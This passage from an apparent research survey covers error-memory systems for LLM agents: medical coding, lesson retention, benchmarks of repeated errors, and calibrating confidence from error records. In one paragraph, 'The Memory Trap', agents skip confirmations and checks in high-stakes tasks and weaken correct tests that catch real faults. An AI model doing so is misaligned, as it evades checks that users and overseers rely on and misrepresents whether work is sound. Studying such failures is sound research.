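*LearnActCoder* (Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete error memory for medical coding, the work of translating a hospital's discharge notes into standard billing codes. GPT-5 acts as both a Coder, which proposes many possible codes, and a Judge, which removes those that the note doesn't support well enough.

Suppose a note mentions pneumonia only as something the doctors considered, but the Coder proposes the code for pneumonia and the Judge accepts it. The memory handles this error in five steps:

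1. The system compares its codes with the billing record and logs pneumonia as a false positive, a code that shouldn't be there.
2. A separate component, the MistakeAnalyzer, reads the note, classifies the error as over-coding and writes an explanation. It adds a general lesson, such as not to code a diagnosis that the note mentions only as a possibility.
3. The system merges this lesson with similar ones.
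4. It gives priority to lessons about frequent errors.
5. It puts the lesson in the Judge's prompt for later notes, because removing codes is the Judge's job. A lesson about a missed code would go to the Coder.

Ghaffari and colleagues built the memory from 25 notes and tested it on 150 others. They compared four versions of the system, three of which used the same 1,028 logged errors in different formats. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, which combine precision (the share of proposed codes that are right) and recall (the share of right codes that the system proposes).

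| Memory | Procedure codes (CPT) | ICD-9 codes, mainly diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.5 | 41.1 |
| Raw examples of errors | 12.1 | 42.5 |
| Summary of reflections | 11.7 | 42.1 |
| Structured lessons | 17.4 | 42.6 |

Structured lessons raised F1 for procedure codes by 5.9 points, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 8.6. The gain for ICD-9 codes could be due to chance. The other two formats have no intervals, so their exact rank is uncertain, but showing the model old errors in raw form clearly didn't help much.

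On 250 notes from a newer collection, memory raised the precision of ICD-10 codes from 36.1% to 40.3% but lowered recall from 48.0% to 44.8%, so F1 hardly changed. The lessons had made the system more cautious, which is useful if a wrong code is worse than a missing one.

### Recognising the error in advance

*DeepEdu-F* scores the similarity between descriptions that the agent wrote after it failed. Before answering, a system has only the new question, and Nguyen and colleagues note that the same mistakes recur on tasks that look different. Their 81% therefore shows that errors recur, but not that a system could predict them.

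The opposite problem arises when a question looks familiar but needs different treatment. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) gives an example with database queries. A request for people aged *at least* 18 needs the condition "age >= 18", but a model may write "age > 18" and leave out everyone who is exactly 18. The correction is worth storing, but applying it to a request for people *strictly above* 18 would introduce an error. A search by text similarity could easily confuse the two requests because they differ by only a few words. COUNTERMEM stores the conditions for using each correction and trains a selector that can choose one record or none.

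*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that lessons written in free text often helped an agent with new cases of the same error, but could worsen its results on cases that only looked similar. Broad, vague lessons did more damage than specific ones, and the errors accumulated as the agent added more lessons. The paper proposes testing each lesson before storing it permanently, using the kind of case it should fix, cases that only look similar, and tasks the agent already solves.

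Some systems don't need to recognise in advance that an error may recur. LearnActCoder gives each role its most important lessons instead of searching old notes for a match, which suits a narrow job where most cases need the same few reminders. The agent in Kansal and colleagues' study loads a lesson only after it has failed the new task. This rules out most false alarms, but the lesson can't prevent the first failure.

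### Whether the diagnosis is right

When an agent is told only that its result was wrong, it has to guess why. In a task with thirty steps, any one of them might have caused the failure.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, reviewed such guesses by hand. Their agents learned only from failed attempts, without seeing the right answer or even an official verdict. Depending on the model, the type of memory and the task, between 25% and 53% of the reviewed updates identified the wrong cause or omitted the real one. GPT-5.6 Sol made fewer such errors than Qwen3.5-27B with the same type of memory, but its lowest rate was still 25%.

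An agent can draw a bad rule from a correct observation. One agent had good reason to go back before starting a new search, but it stored the lesson that it should always go back from a results page. Another stored a rule to give up and escalate after three failed explanations, even when it could still have fixed the problem.

When Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons they had verified by hand, agents solved slightly more of the failed tasks that had produced them. But on new tasks, final performance was no better than with no memory in four of five tests. The lessons were true but too specific to the original tasks. Learning from successful attempts improved performance on new tasks much more, perhaps because a success shows a complete working procedure, while a failure rules out only one approach.

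An outside check can at least keep errors that never happened out of the memory. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites work by Asadolahi and others in which agents without labels judged wrong attempts to be correct and then reused them. *DeepEdu-F* stores a failure only if a comparison with the known answer confirms it. When a new failure occurs in training, the component that diagnoses it can read earlier failures. Together with a better way of editing stored lessons, this raised accuracy on the financial problems from 70.0% to 80.5% in a single run with 200 test questions. The comparison confirms that an answer was wrong but doesn't check the diagnosis.

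Sometimes an answer logged as an error wasn't wrong. LearnActCoder's MistakeAnalyzer attributed 24.9% of the logged errors to gaps in the documentation, usually because the billing record contained a code that the discharge note didn't support. A lesson drawn from such a case could lead the Coder to guess at things the note doesn't mention. The analyzer is a language model, and no professional coders checked its classifications.

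### Whether the model acts on the lesson

Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMBER*, studied errors that web agents repeated within a single task. One kind of agent kept notes and rewrote them all at every step, while the other, AMBER, could only add to its notes. In one task, both tried a "clear" command that didn't exist, got an error message and noted it. The first agent lost the note in its next rewrite and tried the command repeatedly, while AMBER kept the note and didn't try it again.

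The rewriting agent often lost notes like this. Only 25.6% of its error notes remained after two steps, and 0.8% after five. After a rejection, it issued the same invalid action another 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for AMBER. It repeated the action six or more times in 15.4% of cases, compared with 3.3% for AMBER. Keeping the note helped, but even with the note in its prompt, AMBER still repeated rejected actions more than once on average.

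*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) offers an explanation for such repeats in small models. A record of a failed command contains the command itself, and text already in a prompt tends to become more likely in the output. The researchers compared how likely the model was to write the command before the attempt and after the failure was recorded. The tendency to repeat the command outweighed any effect of reading the error message by a median of seven to one. A stored lesson that quotes the wrong answer may therefore make a small model more likely to repeat it, so it seems safer to state what to do instead.

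A benchmark for household robots measures repeats directly. In *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives a long history of simulated events and then a new task that depends on it. For example, the history may show that the top drawer is locked. The *error recurrence rate* over $N$ episodes is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\left(1,\frac{E_i}{\max(1,K_i)}\right),$$

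where $K_i$ is the number of decisions in episode $i$ that depend on memory, and $E_i$ is the number of distinct errors that repeat something the history had already shown to be wrong. An agent that makes two such decisions and tries the locked drawer in one of them scores 0.5 for the episode.

The table shows GPT-5.4-mini's results on the tasks about failed interactions, with either its full text history or one of five memory systems. EMem is the researchers' own system.

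| Memory | Tasks completed | Error recurrence rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full text history | 19.0% | 17.5% |
| MIRIX | 11.0% | 20.5% |
| MemVerse | 14.5% | 24.0% |
| TeleMem | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| MMA | 10.3% | 22.8% |
| EMem | 44.1% | 17.1% |

Models repeated known failures more often with the four existing memory systems than with the plain history. EMem more than doubled the share of tasks completed but barely changed the error recurrence rate, so its advantage must come mostly from helping the model find another approach that works. The recurrence rate is also hard to interpret without the success rate. A small model, InternVL3-8B, had a recurrence rate of only 10.3% on these tasks but completed just 5.3% of them.

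Kansal and colleagues put a lesson into weights instead of the prompt so that the model will act on it. After a failure, the agent reviews its attempt and writes at most 24 short training examples of what it should have done. It then trains a small set of added weights, about 0.02% of the model's size, on these examples while the original weights stay fixed. When the agent later fails a similar task, it can load the added weights and try again.

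On GAIA, a set of 165 research questions for assistants with tools, this raised the success rate of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from 38.8% to 55.8%. Most of that gain doesn't require a lesson, since allowing the original model three tries raised its success rate by 10.9 points.

The 185 earlier failures are a better test of whether the lessons last. Each method had up to two tries each time a task came back.

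| | Retrying without a lesson | With the lesson in added weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved at the first return | 42 of 185 | 52 of 185 |
| Solved at all three returns | 18 of 185 | 35 of 185 |

The lessons helped the agent solve only ten more of the tasks it had failed when it first returned to them, but they made its success much more stable. More than 80% of the old failures still had no lasting fix. Loading the wrong lesson made the agent perform worse than the original model, so errors in matching lessons to tasks matter here too.

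The most impressive gain was in robot control. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6-Astra operate a simulated robot directly and rewrite a short file of lessons after each practice attempt. After at most 15 attempts per task, they froze the file and tested the model on 510 scenes. Success rose from 46.7% to 81.7%. In a separate test on eight tasks, the success rate during practice was 73.8% when the model was told the result of each attempt and 65.0% when it wasn't.

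The setting was much more favourable than in Zhao and colleagues' study. The model practised the test tasks in different scenes, and it could learn from successes as well as failures. Its instructions also presented the notes as hypotheses to check against what the cameras showed.

### When lessons do harm

An agent's average success rate can hide tasks that it can solve without memory but fails with it. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected 355 such failures from five memory systems. The agent had solved each task in all three runs without memory, then failed it with memory. A language model compared the runs to look for the cause of each failure.

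| Likely cause of the failure | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| The agent followed a wrong lesson | 70 |
| It applied a valid lesson outside its scope | 41 |
| It misused a valid lesson | 45 |
| It followed one lesson although a better one was available | 28 |
| No link to any lesson | 171 |

In about half of the failures (52%), the agent had followed a lesson. One such lesson was that a task with a lamp was finished once the object was beside the lit lamp. The record of the run that produced this lesson contradicted it, but the agent saw only the lesson.

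Some of the 171 unexplained failures may be due to agents varying from run to run. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had solved in most earlier runs. A memory system with a similar failure rate on such tasks may not be causing any net harm.

WikiTrace, a memory system for agents, links every lesson to a summary of the original attempt and to its full record. The agent is told to check these sources when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed attempt. In the developers' tests, average success over eight sets of tasks was 79.5% without memory, 87.0% with the lessons alone and 90.2% with the links as well. On tasks it had previously solved, the agent failed 9.7% of the time without memory, 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links as well. A good memory can therefore make an agent more reliable even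 on tasks that it could already do.

Bad lessons can also lead a system to learn them again. Suppose a memory contains the rule "always go back from a results page." Agents that follow this rule produce records full of unnecessary backward steps. When the system searches those records for new lessons, it may infer the same rule again, even if someone has deleted the original. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. They found links between earlier and later rules that are consistent with this explanation, but the links alone don't prove that one rule caused the other.

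One alternative is to store only what happened and how it turned out. For each new task, the system writes fresh advice from similar past attempts, then discards it. On household tasks with the Llama-4-Scout model, the success rate was 54.7% with temporary advice, 29.3% without memory and 7.2% with ExpeL, a well-known system that stores rules. Temporary advice had the best result in seven of nine combinations of model and task. Mistakes in past attempts can still carry over into new advice.

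Lessons that are harmless individually can still reduce accuracy when too many accumulate. In one *DeepEdu-F* experiment, an agent could add lessons but never revise or delete them. Its accuracy on validation questions peaked at 56.95% after 150 training steps. After 1,000 steps, it had 919 lessons and its accuracy had fallen to 6.85%, mostly because it no longer returned answers in the required form.

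A lesson that is correct in a harmless situation can be dangerous elsewhere. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models as agents, including Claude and GPT-5.6 models. When users asked the agents to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, the agents stored this preference and later skipped confirmation and checks in simulated high-stakes tasks. In another experiment, the agents had properly repaired outdated software tests, but their notes about this work then led them to weaken correct tests that were catching real faults.

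### Turning a record of errors into confidence

These studies measure whether agents make fewer mistakes, not whether their confidence is calibrated. *DeepEdu-F* reports accuracy on its financial problems, and LearnActCoder reports precision, recall and F1. The studies of added weights, web agents, household robots, linked evidence, temporary advice and robot control report task success, and some also count repeated errors. LearnActCoder's Coder attaches a confidence score to each code it proposes, but the reported gains are in the codes themselves. REHEARSE and the retrieved past cases in the previous section measured calibration, but they supplied marked answers rather than lessons about recurring errors.

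An error memory could improve confidence as well. Suppose a model is right on 80% of database queries in general, but the record shows only two right out of eight for requests that say "at least". A confidence of 80% would ignore the record, while 25% would put a lot of trust in eight cases. A compromise is to treat the general 80% as though it were ten past cases, eight of them right, and add the eight real ones:

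$$\frac{8+2}{10+8} \approx 56\%.$$

More generally, if the expected accuracy is $p_0$, its weight is $m$ cases, and the record shows $r$ right out of $n$, the confidence is

$$\frac{m\,p_0 + r}{m+n}.$$

The weight reflects how much accuracy is likely to differ between kinds of question. In Bayesian terms, a weight of 10 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points around the 80%. If accuracy varies more than that, the weight should be smaller. With a weight of 3, the same record gives 40%. A developer can try several weights on older answers and keep the one with the best Brier score on later ones. The choice matters less with more evidence. For example, a record of 20 right out of 80 gives 31% even with a weight of 10.

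The formula needs successes as well as failures. A memory that stores only errors would hold six examples here, but it would also hold six if the model had answered 594 of 600 such requests correctly, in which case the confidence should be about 99%. LearnActCoder's memory and the failure store in *DeepEdu-F* contain only errors, so neither is enough to calculate the confidence. WikiTrace and the system with temporary advice keep both successes and failures. The advice system also averages past rewards on similar tasks, giving more weight to close and recent matches, but it uses the average to decide what kind of advice to write. Averaging right-or-wrong outcomes in the same way would give a confidence.

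### Calibration within groups

A model is *calibrated within groups* if its confidence matches its accuracy in each group of questions separately:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c,\ \text{group} = g) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ and } g.$$

Remembering recurring errors is a stricter requirement than ordinary calibration. Suppose a model answers 200 requests with 80% confidence and gets 160 right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. Twenty of the requests contain the phrase "at least", and the model gets five of those right, along with 155 of the other 180. Its confidence is therefore 55 points too high on the "at least" requests and about 6 points too low on the rest.

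Lowering the confidence to 56% for the small group of "at least" requests still leaves it above the exact 25%. But it raises AUROC from 0.50 to 0.67, as much as lowering it to 25% would, because AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. A person with time to check twenty answers would find fifteen errors by choosing answers to "at least" requests, compared with about four by choosing at random. The model's answers haven't changed, so the only improvement is in knowing which ones are likely to be wrong.

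The groups must be ones the system can recognise before it answers. Suppose the model gets 95% of "strictly above" requests right, but the system mistakes one for an "at least" request. The system then gives the answer the 56% confidence meant for "at least" requests, which is 39 points too low. If it also adds the stored lesson about "at least" requests to the prompt, the model may replace a right condition with a wrong one.

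When the system regularly confuses the two kinds of request, the error is harder to detect. If half of the requests it puts in the group actually contain "strictly above", accuracy in the group is 60%, halfway between 25% and 95%. A confidence of 60% is calibrated for the group as the system defines it, but it is 35 points too high for one kind of request and 35 points too low for the other. Smaller groups would separate the two kinds, but each group would have fewer cases. With eight cases, an observed accuracy of 25% has a standard error of about 15 points.

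As with the tax law questions earlier, a lesson that works makes the old record out of date. Suppose one raises accuracy on "at least" requests from 25% to 95%. At the old 56%, the model is now underconfident by 39 points. If it gets 19 of the next 20 right, the formula gives

$$\frac{8+2+19}{10+8+20} \approx 76\%,$$

which is still 19 points too low. Starting a new count when the lesson enters the memory would give (8 + 19)/(10 + 20) = 90%.

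Starting a new count from 80% assumes that the lesson works before anyone has checked. The record of how well earlier lessons have lasted would be a better guide. In Kansal and colleagues' experiment, 77% of the repairs that worked at the first return also worked at the second. The old count, two right out of eight, still describes the model whenever the system fails to find the lesson. A system therefore needs separate counts for answers with and without the lesson in the prompt.
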